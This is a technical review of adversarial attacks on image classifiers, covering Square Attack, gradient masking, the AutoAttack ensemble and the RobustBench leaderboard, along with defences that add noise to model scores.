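Square Attack worked well on all three ordinary networks, so it doesn't need convolutions. On two similar datasets, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters, it reduced such networks' accuracy to 7.2% or less. The overlap argument could explain this, since it requires only that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes. But Alter and colleagues didn't compare squares with scattered pixels, so the attack may have succeeded more because the perturbation was large than because of its shape.

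The large Kolmogorov–Arnold network is an exception. Its accuracy was 24.2% under Square Attack and 0% under NES. Alter and colleagues suggest that gradient estimates may be more accurate on these networks. They also gave NES about 12,000 queries per image, at least twice as many as Square Attack had, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is more efficient. The PGD result confirms that most of the network's apparent resistance to Square Attack wasn't real robustness.

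Alter and colleagues also tested convolutional networks whose filters are made of learned curves. On MNIST, Square Attack left these with 38 to 58% accuracy, compared with 0.4 to 27% for ordinary convolutional networks. But on CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 8/255, no network of either type kept more than 1.5% accuracy.

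## Robust models on which gradients mislead

On the large Kolmogorov–Arnold network, Square Attack did much worse than white-box PGD. On some other networks, it does better. This shouldn't happen if PGD is working properly, because an attacker with the model's weights can do everything an attacker with only its scores can. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore lists a black-box attack beating a white-box one among the warning signs of gradient masking. It examined nine defences, presented at a 2018 conference, whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of them relied on misleading gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

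### How a large step gets past a misleading gradient

Two invented losses show what can go wrong for PGD. In the first case, a network ignores any brightness up to 0.3, and the attacker is changing a square patch of four black pixels. The margin loss is

$$L_{\text{flat}} = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{4} \max(0,\; x_i - 0.3)$$

When all four pixels are 0, the loss is 1 and its gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to step in. An attacker who estimates the gradient with shifts of 0.001 gets the same score every time, so the estimate is also zero. But raising the whole patch to 0.6 lowers the loss to −0.2, and the attack succeeds.

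The other loss is jagged. Let *s* be 0 when all the values in a square are at their lower limit and 1 when they are at their upper limit:

$$L_{\text{jagged}} = 0.3 - 0.5s + 0.05\sin(40s)$$

At *s* = 0 the slope is +1.5, so raising the square appears to hurt the attack. A PGD step would lower the square, but it is already at its lower limit, so it stays there.

| How far the square moves | Flat loss | Jagged loss |
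|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2% of the way | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Halfway | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| All the way | −0.20 | −0.16 |

PGD follows the slope at the current point, which gives information only about the second row. Square Attack compares the first row with the last. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, it can change a pixel value by up to 0.6 in one step, even late in a run, while a common PGD setting on MNIST uses steps of 0.01.

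PGD can often escape a jagged surface by restarting from a random point. On the jagged loss above, any start in roughly the upper half of the range leads to a dip where the loss is negative. But if ten separate squares all had to start in the upper half of their ranges, only about one random start in a thousand would work.

### A digit classifier tested under a different norm

The flat loss imitates a real network. Mądry and colleagues trained the MNIST network from the public challenge that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked, using PGD examples with an L-infinity limit of 0.3. PGD works normally on it under that limit, but fails under an L2 limit. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network in the same way and found the reason in its first layer. The layer had learned filters of the form

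$$z = \max(0,\; \alpha(x - 0.3))$$

Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L-infinity attacker can't raise them far enough to activate these filters. An L2 attacker can activate them by changing a few pixels a lot, but the derivative is zero until a pixel passes 0.3, and the loss looks like a step.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the Mądry network under three L2 limits, with up to 10,000 queries for the black-box attacks. The table gives robust accuracy:

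| Attack | Limit 2.0 | Limit 2.5 | Limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack, one run | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a perturbation limit of 2.5, the network had 36.0% robust accuracy against PGD with 100 restarts but only 2.4% against a single run of Square Attack.

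SignHunter and SimBA also didn't use gradients in these experiments, but they did worse than PGD. SignHunter changes all 784 pixels by the same amount, which under an L2 limit of 2.5 is 2.5/28, or about 0.09, far too little to push a black pixel past the threshold. By contrast, in Square Attack's L2 version, an 8-pixel window with a squared norm of 1 (out of the 6.25 allowed) changes each of its two peak pixels by about 0.49.

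The threshold doesn't explain SimBA's failure, because Andriushchenko and colleagues had tuned its step size to 0.5. But at that size, SimBA reaches the limit after 25 accepted steps, probably before it finds the pixels that matter.

Attacks other than Square Attack can also expose this kind of network. Tramèr and Boneh detected the masking with decision-based attacks, and several attacks together reduced the robust accuracy of their own version of the network to 11.3% at a limit of 2.0. They also trained a network on PGD examples in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms at once. This training masked the L1 and L2 gradients too, and gradient-free attacks reduced the network's robust accuracy to only 52%.

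### Logit pairing, logit squeezing and post-averaging

Two defences from 2018 that need little computation produce a loss surface closer to the jagged one. Both act on the logits, the raw scores before a network turns them into probabilities. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired training images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted the loss around test images in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) and found surfaces with many local peaks. For some images, PGD succeeded from only a few starting points.

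These are the robust accuracies from their paper and the Square Attack paper, with L-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | PGD, default steps | PGD, tuned, one run | PGD, tuned, many restarts | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
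| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

On MNIST, the gradient-based attack used 10,000 runs of 200 steps, or up to two million gradient computations per image. Square Attack got similar results from one run with at most 20,000 queries.

Square Attack's results are less impressive on CIFAR-10, where a single PGD run of 400 steps with a larger step size did about as well. Much of logit squeezing's apparent robustness there therefore came from poor PGD settings, and an evaluator could have discovered this without a black-box attack.

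The largest gap between PGD and Square Attack in the Square Attack paper is on post-averaging, a defence that averages the classifier's outputs over points sampled from several spheres around the image. Its inventors had measured its robustness with PGD. With an epsilon of 8/255, PGD left 88.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Square Attack left 15.8%. On ImageNet, PGD left 76.1% and Square Attack 0.4%. The ImageNet classifier's accuracy without any attack was 77.3%, so PGD had lowered it by only 1.2 percentage points. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't investigate why PGD failed.

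### A close contest on adversarially trained networks

Square Attack can also compete where gradients are useful. Under the L-infinity limit of 0.3 that they were trained for, the Mądry network and a similar one trained with TRADES (a form of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness) had become standard targets. Researchers had spent years trying to lower their robust accuracy, mostly with white-box attacks and no limit on computation. The last column comes from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*:

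| Network | Best earlier result | Square Attack, 50 runs of 20,000 queries | Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 88.13% | 88.25% | 88.56% |
| TRADES | 93.33% | 92.58% | 92.97% |

Square Attack set a new record on TRADES, by 75 images out of 10,000, and missed the record on the Mądry network by 12.

The 50 runs were expensive. An image counts as fooled if any run succeeds, so every image that survives takes a million queries. For the Mądry network, that makes almost nine billion queries in total, which is practical only because the network is tiny. The extra runs gained less than half a percentage point over a single short one. (The paper also gives two different sizes for the first square on MNIST, 80% of the image in the main text and 30% in the appendix, so anyone repeating the experiment should try both.)

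Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SignHunter left the Mądry network with 91.47% accuracy. Their comparison is unfair because SignHunter had only 5,000 queries, but the single short run in the last column also used 5,000 and still did about three points better.

### Two later cases

Masking doesn't require an unusual defence. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. They trained only the new part, for at most one epoch and with a very low learning rate. Every component was differentiable, and they had added nothing to disrupt the gradients. On 500 images with an epsilon of 8/255, the accuracies were:

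| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| PGD, 5 restarts | 88% |
| Two stronger gradient attacks combined | 75% |
| PGD with estimated gradients | 5% |
| Square Attack | 1% |
| PGD that ignores the front end when computing gradients | 0% |

The last row is a white-box attack too. The front end changes images so little that an attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient. Estimated gradients also worked well, so masking doesn't always defeat gradient estimation.

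In a less clear-cut case from June 2026, Zou, Zhao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*). The network picks a label, sometimes at random, and receives a reward if the label is correct. Under PGD with an L2 limit of 7, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.8% accuracy, compared with 5.0% for the same network with ordinary training. Successive PGD steps on the reinforcement-trained network tended to point in slightly opposite directions, and its gradients were about a sixth as large as those of the ordinarily trained one.

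After Square Attack, the advantage was gone, with accuracy at 12.0% for reinforcement learning and 11.6% for ordinary training. But earlier attacks had removed most of it. Square Attack came last in a series, the figures appear to be cumulative, and AutoAttack's improved PGD had already reduced accuracy to 16.7% and 15.4%. (These attacks seem to have used a tighter limit than the first PGD test, so only the gap between the two networks is comparable.) Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network also reduced the reinforcement learning network's accuracy to 8.3%. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes adversarial examples harder to find.

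### When random search is misled too

Random search needs scores that change when the image gets closer to a wrong label. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 150 and the next class 30. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next class's probability rounds to zero, and so does the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If a square narrows the gap from 120 to 112, an attacker who sees logits can keep the square, but one who sees only probabilities gets 1 and 0 both times. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with this kind of vanishing gradient. Their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 79.7% robust accuracy, while Square Attack left 48.0%.

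Noisy scores are also a problem, and some defences make them noisy on purpose. Boytsov and colleagues built an ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18s that uses one of them, chosen at random, for each query. The loss may then fall only because a different network was used. PGD reduced this ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%, but Square Attack left it at 76%.

Square Attack can greatly overestimate robustness even when the model isn't randomized. When Boytsov and colleagues put their front end before a network with mild adversarial training, accuracy was 92.4% under gradient attacks, 41.0% under Square Attack and 15.2% on examples transferred from another model. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a different attack may succeed.

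This affects a common check, in which researchers compare a gradient-free attack with a white-box one and, if the white-box attack lowers accuracy more, take that as a sign that gradients are informative. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 81.8% accuracy under Square Attack and 76.6% under gradient attacks for a randomised classifier. The randomness could have weakened Square Attack, as it did with the ensemble, so this gap may not show that the gradients are informative. The paper sensibly adds transfer attacks and warns that stronger attacks may lower the figure further.

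Another way to check a gradient attack, without running a second attack, is to let it change every pixel to any value. An attacker can then replace the whole image, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers that read marks on ballots, reports a gradient attack that still left 16% robust accuracy at that limit, so the attack was clearly failing.

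*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses SPSA, which estimates gradients from random shifts much as NES does. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one type of classifier, and the paper concludes that the others have no gradient masking. The same test would have wrongly ruled out gradient masking in a network trained with logit squeezing on MNIST. Mosbach and colleagues found that this network kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA and 39.0% under a single tuned PGD run, although its true accuracy under attack was at most 2.6%.

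## Square Attack in AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD, SPSA and Square Attack each badly overestimate the robustness of some networks, so running only one of them can be very misleading. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs three white-box attacks and then Square Attack, with the same settings for every network, and has since become the usual test for new robust image classifiers.

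### Why defences needed a standard test

By 2020, researchers had proposed many defences and broken most of them. They usually tested their own defences with PGD, whose results depend heavily on the step size and the loss. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could get the test wrong, because the attack had to be retuned for each new defence. On one CIFAR-10 network, whose developers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy, gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss left 89.48%, while gradient steps on a different loss, aimed at particular wrong classes, left 0%.

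The inventor of a defence also has little incentive to search for the attack settings that would break it. When the settings are fixed, the evaluator chooses only the norm and epsilon, and results from different papers can be compared.

### The four attacks

| Order | Attack | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD on the cross-entropy loss | 100 steps |
| 2 | Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | 100 steps for each of nine target classes |
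| 3 | Targeted FAB | 100 steps for each of nine target classes |
| 4 | Square Attack | One run of up to 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically, starting at twice epsilon. In a run of 100 steps, the attacker checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size halves if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size didn't change at the last check. After each halving, the attacker continues from the best image found so far.

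Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the networks. Where APGD lost, the best PGD version was mostly the one with a fixed step of twice epsilon, which usually does badly. They describe PGD with such long steps as a kind of informed random search, and suspect that the defences in these networks had made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps.

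The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss deals with networks whose logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}$ are the logits in descending order, the attacker maximises

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the margin. Logits of 10 for the correct class and 7 and 4 for the next two give −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 still gives −0.5, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would vanish. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with the target class's logit and slightly changes the denominator.

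The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Targeting these classes improved on untargeted APGD with the DLR loss for 35 of 36 networks across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 percentage points.

FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and it succeeds if that perturbation is within epsilon. It uses gradients of the logits, but Croce and Hein found that it often still works when gradient masking makes PGD fail.

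Square Attack uses the AutoAttack schedule described earlier, which starts with squares covering 80% of the image. On CIFAR-10, the squares shrink from 29 pixels wide to about 3.

### Equal attacks that fool different images

An ensemble gets a lower robust accuracy than its members if they fool different images. Suppose a network classifies ten test images correctly, and each attack on its own fools five of them:

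| Attack | Images it fools alone | Robust accuracy alone | Robust accuracy after running it in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Targeted APGD | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 50% | 40% |
| Targeted FAB | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 50% | 40% |
| Square Attack | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 50% | 20% |

AutoAttack counts the network as fooled on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. Together, the attacks find adversarial examples for eight of the ten images, so the network's robust accuracy is 20%. Averaging the four results would overstate it as 50%.

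FAB adds nothing here, even though on its own it is as strong as the others. Square Attack adds 20 points because it fools the model on two images where the white-box attacks fail. The order of the attacks affects how much each one adds but not the final figure.

### Which images reach Square Attack

AutoAttack's code first removes the images that the network already mislabels, then runs each attack only on the images where all the earlier attacks failed. In the example, Square Attack would run on images 7 to 10. The images that reach Square Attack are the hardest for gradient attacks, and a robust network leaves many of them. To measure each attack's strength alone, an evaluator can instead run all four on the full test set.

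The *AutoAttack* documentation (Croce and Hein, 2020) also describes AutoAttack+, a version that needs more computation. It adds untargeted APGD on the DLR loss and untargeted FAB, and gives the untargeted white-box attacks five restarts each. Square Attack still gets one run of 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack's version for randomised defences leaves out both Square Attack and FAB. It runs untargeted APGD with each of the two losses and averages 20 gradients at every step. In their original study, Croce and Hein adapted Square Attack to random networks by accepting a square only if it improved the average loss over 20 evaluations. This adapted attack, with 1,000 iterations, did far worse than APGD. On one randomised network it left 78.61% robust accuracy, against 48.81% for APGD on the cross-entropy loss. Omitting Square Attack saves time, but it leaves this version with no attack that can succeed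 where gradients are misleading.

The standard code also causes problems with random networks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAttackFix*, point out that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single evaluation. A perturbation that fools the network on only one run in five may happen to succeed on that evaluation. The code then stores the perturbation and doesn't attack the image again, even though the network would probably classify it correctly on a second evaluation. Croce and Hein's original experiments avoided this problem by evaluating each candidate five times and keeping the one that fooled the network most often.

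### Results on 49 deterministic networks

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on over 50 networks from 35 papers. On 48 of the 49 deterministic networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points on 13 networks and 30 points on eight. The largest was on an MNIST network, whose robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. On the remaining deterministic network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the developers, who had used 180 restarts of PGD with 200 steps each.

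Croce and Hein give the robust accuracy for each attack alone and for all four together, but not for the three white-box attacks combined. Square Attack's exact addition is therefore unknown. It can't be larger than the gap between the best single white-box attack and the full ensemble, and the last column shows the largest such gap in each group:

| Networks | Number | Square Attack alone was lowest | Most it can have added on any network |
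|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity | 9 | 8, plus one tie | 5.57 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 31 | 1 | 13.84 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 2 | 0 | 0.06 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 1 | 0 | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, L2 | 6 | 0 | 0 points |

Square Attack alone gave the lowest robust accuracy on nine of the 49 networks. On MNIST, adding the three white-box attacks to Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.16 points.

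The 13.84 points come from a single CIFAR-10 network. On the other 39 networks outside MNIST, Square Attack can have added at most 2.17 points, and on 26 of them at most 0.1. On the network with the 2.17-point limit, targeted APGD and FAB left almost equal accuracies, 29.73% and 29.10%, while Square Attack left 66.77%. Much of the gain there probably came from APGD and FAB fooling different images, so Square Attack probably added less than 2.17 points.

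Square Attack alone would be a poor substitute for the full AutoAttack ensemble. On 17 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at an epsilon of 8/255, it left accuracy 6 to 15 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did, and on the other eight it left accuracy over 20 points higher. Another CIFAR-10 network, tested at an epsilon of 0.02, kept 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack but only 0.01% under targeted APGD. Targeted APGD was the most reliable attack in the ensemble, within 12 points of the best single attack on every network.

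### The warning for masked gradients

The network with the 13.84-point gap uses a defence called k-winners-take-all. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. These are its robust accuracies, starting from 79.28% without an attack:

| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The inventors' own evaluation | 52.4% |
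| Targeted FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Targeted APGD | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 10 restarts of 10,000 queries, 500 images | 8.0% |
| Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.40% |

FAB never succeeded. AutoAttack exposed most of the exaggeration, but its own figure was still more than twice the lowest one in the table.

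The last result comes from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the leaderboard of the same name. Because of this network, they added a warning to AutoAttack that now appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks have finished. On a test set of 10,000 images, that means more than 20 images.

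The threshold is low because even a small gain by a black-box attack suggests gradient masking. The warning indicates that the reported accuracy may be too high, but doesn't correct it. The next step is an adaptive attack designed for the particular defence. For k-winners-take-all, restarting Square Attack was enough.

No warning appears if a defence defeats both the white-box attacks and Square Attack, so the absence of a warning is weaker evidence than a warning.

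### How RobustBench works

RobustBench is a public website that ranks networks by robust accuracy, with separate leaderboards for different threat models (combinations of norm and epsilon). For the L-infinity norm, epsilon is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For the L2 norm, it is 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Other leaderboards rank networks by accuracy on images with ordinary faults such as noise or blur, without any attacker. There is no leaderboard for MNIST, the dataset on which Square Attack contributed most.

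Croce and colleagues accept only networks that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the image is generally not zero. This excludes defences that round pixel values to a few levels.
- The same image always produces the same output.
- The network doesn't solve an optimisation problem for each image before classifying it, as some defences do when they search for the closest image that a generator can produce.

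The RobustBench maintainers argue that defences which break these rules often hinder standard attacks without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on such defences. An entry also needs a public paper and normally a copy of the trained network, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. They test ImageNet entries on a fixed set of 5,000 images.

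Anyone can then try to find a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did by using another attack. The leaderboard has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from any valid evaluation, so a more successful adaptive attack overrides AutoAttack's result. For k-winners-take-all, the two columns would show 18.50% and 7.40%. Most corrections are much smaller. The three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 had robust accuracies of 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% under AutoAttack, and the best known figures were lower by at most 0.06 points.

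### The standings in July 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on four of the leaderboards. Variants of one method, MeanSparse, had the highest AutoAttack accuracy on all four:

| Leaderboard | Networks | Leader's accuracy without an attack | Leader's accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
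| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

In Croce and Hein's 2020 study, the best CIFAR-10 network had 59.53% robust accuracy under the same L-infinity limit, so the record has since risen by almost 16 points. But progress on the leaderboards seems to have stalled, since the newest network listed there dates from 2024.

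MeanSparse modifies a network after training by suppressing small deviations of its internal features from their averages. This can also weaken gradients, so adaptive attacks are particularly worthwhile against it. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack accuracy, and the order could differ in the column for the best known accuracy.

Bunzel mainly complains that papers on robust networks rarely report how much accuracy the networks lose on unattacked images. The CIFAR-10 leader under the L-infinity limit is 5.9 points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary classifier. The average gap between robust networks and ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture ranges from 3.5 points on the L2 leaderboard to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists accuracy on unattacked images and includes an ordinarily trained network for reference, but it doesn't pair each robust network with an ordinary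 one of the same architecture.

### Whether Square Attack is worth its cost

In 2025, Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is more?*, measured what each part of AutoAttack adds. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks. Three had ordinary adversarial training, and the fourth was a ResNet-18 with k-winners-take-all. The table compares one of the three, a WideResNet, with the ResNet-18 under an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Queries here include gradient computations and are averages over all images:

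| Attacks run so far | WideResNet: images fooled | Queries | Seconds | k-winners: images fooled | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 74 | 64.3% | 142 | 22 |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 556 | 75.6% | 629 | 193 |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 1,258 | 75.6% | 1,267 | 359 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 2,449 | 86.5% | 1,818 | 672 |

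(The percentages appear to include images that the networks mislabelled before any attack.)

On the WideResNet, Square Attack used half of all the queries and fooled no additional images. The results for the other two adversarially trained networks were nearly the same. Square Attack uses so many queries because it runs after the other attacks, on the images they failed to fool. About 68% of the images reached Square Attack and survived all 5,000 queries, which works out at roughly 3,400 queries per test image. On a more robust network, Square Attack uses more queries and usually fools fewer additional images.

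Square Attack raised the share of fooled images on the k-winners-take-all network by 10.9 percentage points. The gain ranged from 9.6 to 10.9 points when Melis and colleagues varied the starting points and the gradient averaging. FAB fooled no additional images on this network and at most one more per 1,000 on the others.

Melis and colleagues therefore recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust networks and keeping the full ensemble for when someone suspects gradient masking. But Square Attack's result is often the reason for that suspicion, and an evaluator who leaves it out also loses AutoAttack's warning. The shorter evaluation is reasonable for a familiar kind of adversarial training but risky for a new defence, which most evaluations test.

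Running Square Attack on a random sample of test images could be a compromise that takes less compute. If the attack can fool a network on an extra 10% of its test images, the chance that a random 200 include none of them is less than one in a billion. If it can fool the network on only an extra 1%, a sample of that size would miss them all about 13% of the time.

The full test is slow but feasible for most laboratories. On one V100 graphics processor, it took Croce and colleagues 11.8 hours for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit and 1.6 hours for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The results barely change with the random seed, with a standard deviation in robust accuracy of at most 0.018 points across four seeds.

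### Ensembles without Square Attack

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduces AutoAE, a method that automatically chooses the attacks in an ensemble and how many steps each one gets. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack that fools the most additional images per extra gradient step.

This is greedy search again, as in the parsimonious attack, but here the objective is submodular. An attack can't add an image that the ensemble has already fooled, so its gain can only shrink as the ensemble grows. The greedy ensemble therefore provably fools at least 63% as many images as the best possible ensemble with the same number of steps. This guarantee applies only to the network and images used to build the ensemble, not to new defences.

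Liu and colleagues gave AutoAE eleven candidate attacks, all gradient-based. They used two older robust networks to build one ensemble for L-infinity limits and another for L2 limits, then tested the ensembles on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. AutoAE did at least as well as AutoAttack and another automatically built ensemble on 44 defences, and set a record on 29. But the gains were tiny. On the ten strongest CIFAR-10 networks under the L-infinity limit, AutoAE lowered AutoAttack's figures by between 0.01 and 0.09 points.

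These results agree with those of Melis and colleagues. Square Attack is almost unnecessary on networks that meet RobustBench's rules and have useful gradients. But AutoAE includes no gradient-free attack, so it cannot detect the exceptions.

Adaptive Auto Attack, another alternative, reduces computation by giving up on images that look too hard to attack. Ye Liu and colleagues report that it lowers robust accuracy further than existing attacks on nearly 50 defences, with a tenth as many iterations on average. It won a 2021 competition for white-box attacks with 1,681 teams. Abandoning hard images is sensible for an attacker with a fixed amount of computation, but a different kind of attack may succeed on those images.

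### Defences fitted to the test

A fixed public test encourages people to optimise for it. A team can train dozens of variants of a defence, run AutoAttack on each and publish the one with the highest score. Some of that score may reflect weaknesses in AutoAttack's four attacks. This can happen without cheating, since choosing the best variant is normal practice.

New attacks have a similar problem. Researchers have tested them so often on the same CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues that in 2021 the best and second-best results on it were only 0.03 points apart. Croce and colleagues warn that such small differences may come from fitting the attack to that network, and offer their collection of more than 80 networks as a broader test.

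RobustBench addresses defences overfitted to AutoAttack with a second column, which corrects a network's score when another attack lowers it further. Anyone can download most of the leading networks and design an attack for them, but the column is useful only if people do so. An earlier website, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers' evaluations and received too few. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, so each has at least one result, but the corrections still depend on volunteers. A network with no correction may therefore have withstood many adaptive attacks or never faced one.

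Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was sufficient. Low robust accuracy under AutoAttack shows that a defence is not robust, because the attack has found actual adversarial examples. High robust accuracy is a reason to try an adaptive attack as well, especially if the defence does something unusual to gradients.

A related objection is that the entry rules may discourage research on randomised defences and others that the leaderboard excludes. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it less harmful than a leaderboard full of unreliable figures, and they promise to relax the rules if better tests appear. They also accept that randomness can improve robustness, so an excluded defence isn't necessarily worthless.

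### Whether the limits are realistic

An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value by up to eight brightness levels. An L2 limit of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image allows only about 2.3 levels per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier papers, in which researchers had chosen them so that the correct label stays the same.

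Real attackers don't have to respect either limit. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change a small area completely, and the camera then adds its own distortions. Croce and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, and that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in actual use. They consider the limits realistic where an attacker can submit a digital image directly, for example to a system that detects copyright violations.

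A score under one limit may not carry over to another. The Mądry MNIST network's score, for example, did not carry over to L2 attacks. RobustBench deliberately tests networks under the limits they were trained for, which makes comparisons between training methods fairer but also means the leaderboard shows each network under favourable conditions.

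## Defences that disturb the returned scores

SimBA, Square Attack and vertex search all decide which changes to keep by comparing the loss of a trial image with the loss of the current one. Several defences make that comparison unreliable without retraining the network, so the attacker keeps some changes that hinder the attack and discards some that help it.

### How noise misleads the search

Suppose a proposal truly lowers the loss by 0.01, and each reading of the loss contains independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02, or about 0.028. The chance of a wrong decision is

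$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.01}{0.028}\right) \approx 0.36$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin flip would be wrong 50% of the time, so the reading still tells the attacker something. With a proposal that lowers the loss by 0.1, the error rate is only about one in 5,000, so the noise mostly spoils small steps.

The damage builds up when the attacker stores the current image's loss instead of querying it again, as SimBA and Square Attack do. The search keeps low readings, and some of them are low only by chance. If the stored reading is 0.04 too low, the attacker accepts the same helpful proposal only when the proposal's reading is at least 0.03 too low, which happens 7% of the time. The search can then stall for a long time.

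An attacker can average several readings of each image. Averaging ten readings of each reduces the error rate from 36% to 13%, and averaging 22 reduces it to 5%. If the improvement is half as large, the attacker needs four times as many readings to reach the same error rate.

### Noise in the input, the features or the logits

In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) added a little random noise to every submitted image and reported that this neutralised most query-based attacks. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) thought this result overestimated the defence, because an attacker can respond with larger trial changes. NES almost never failed on a CIFAR-10 network when its probes were as large as the noise.

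Qin and colleagues also prove a bound on how often input noise misleads random search:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \frac{2L_0\,\nu\sqrt{d}}{|h|}$$

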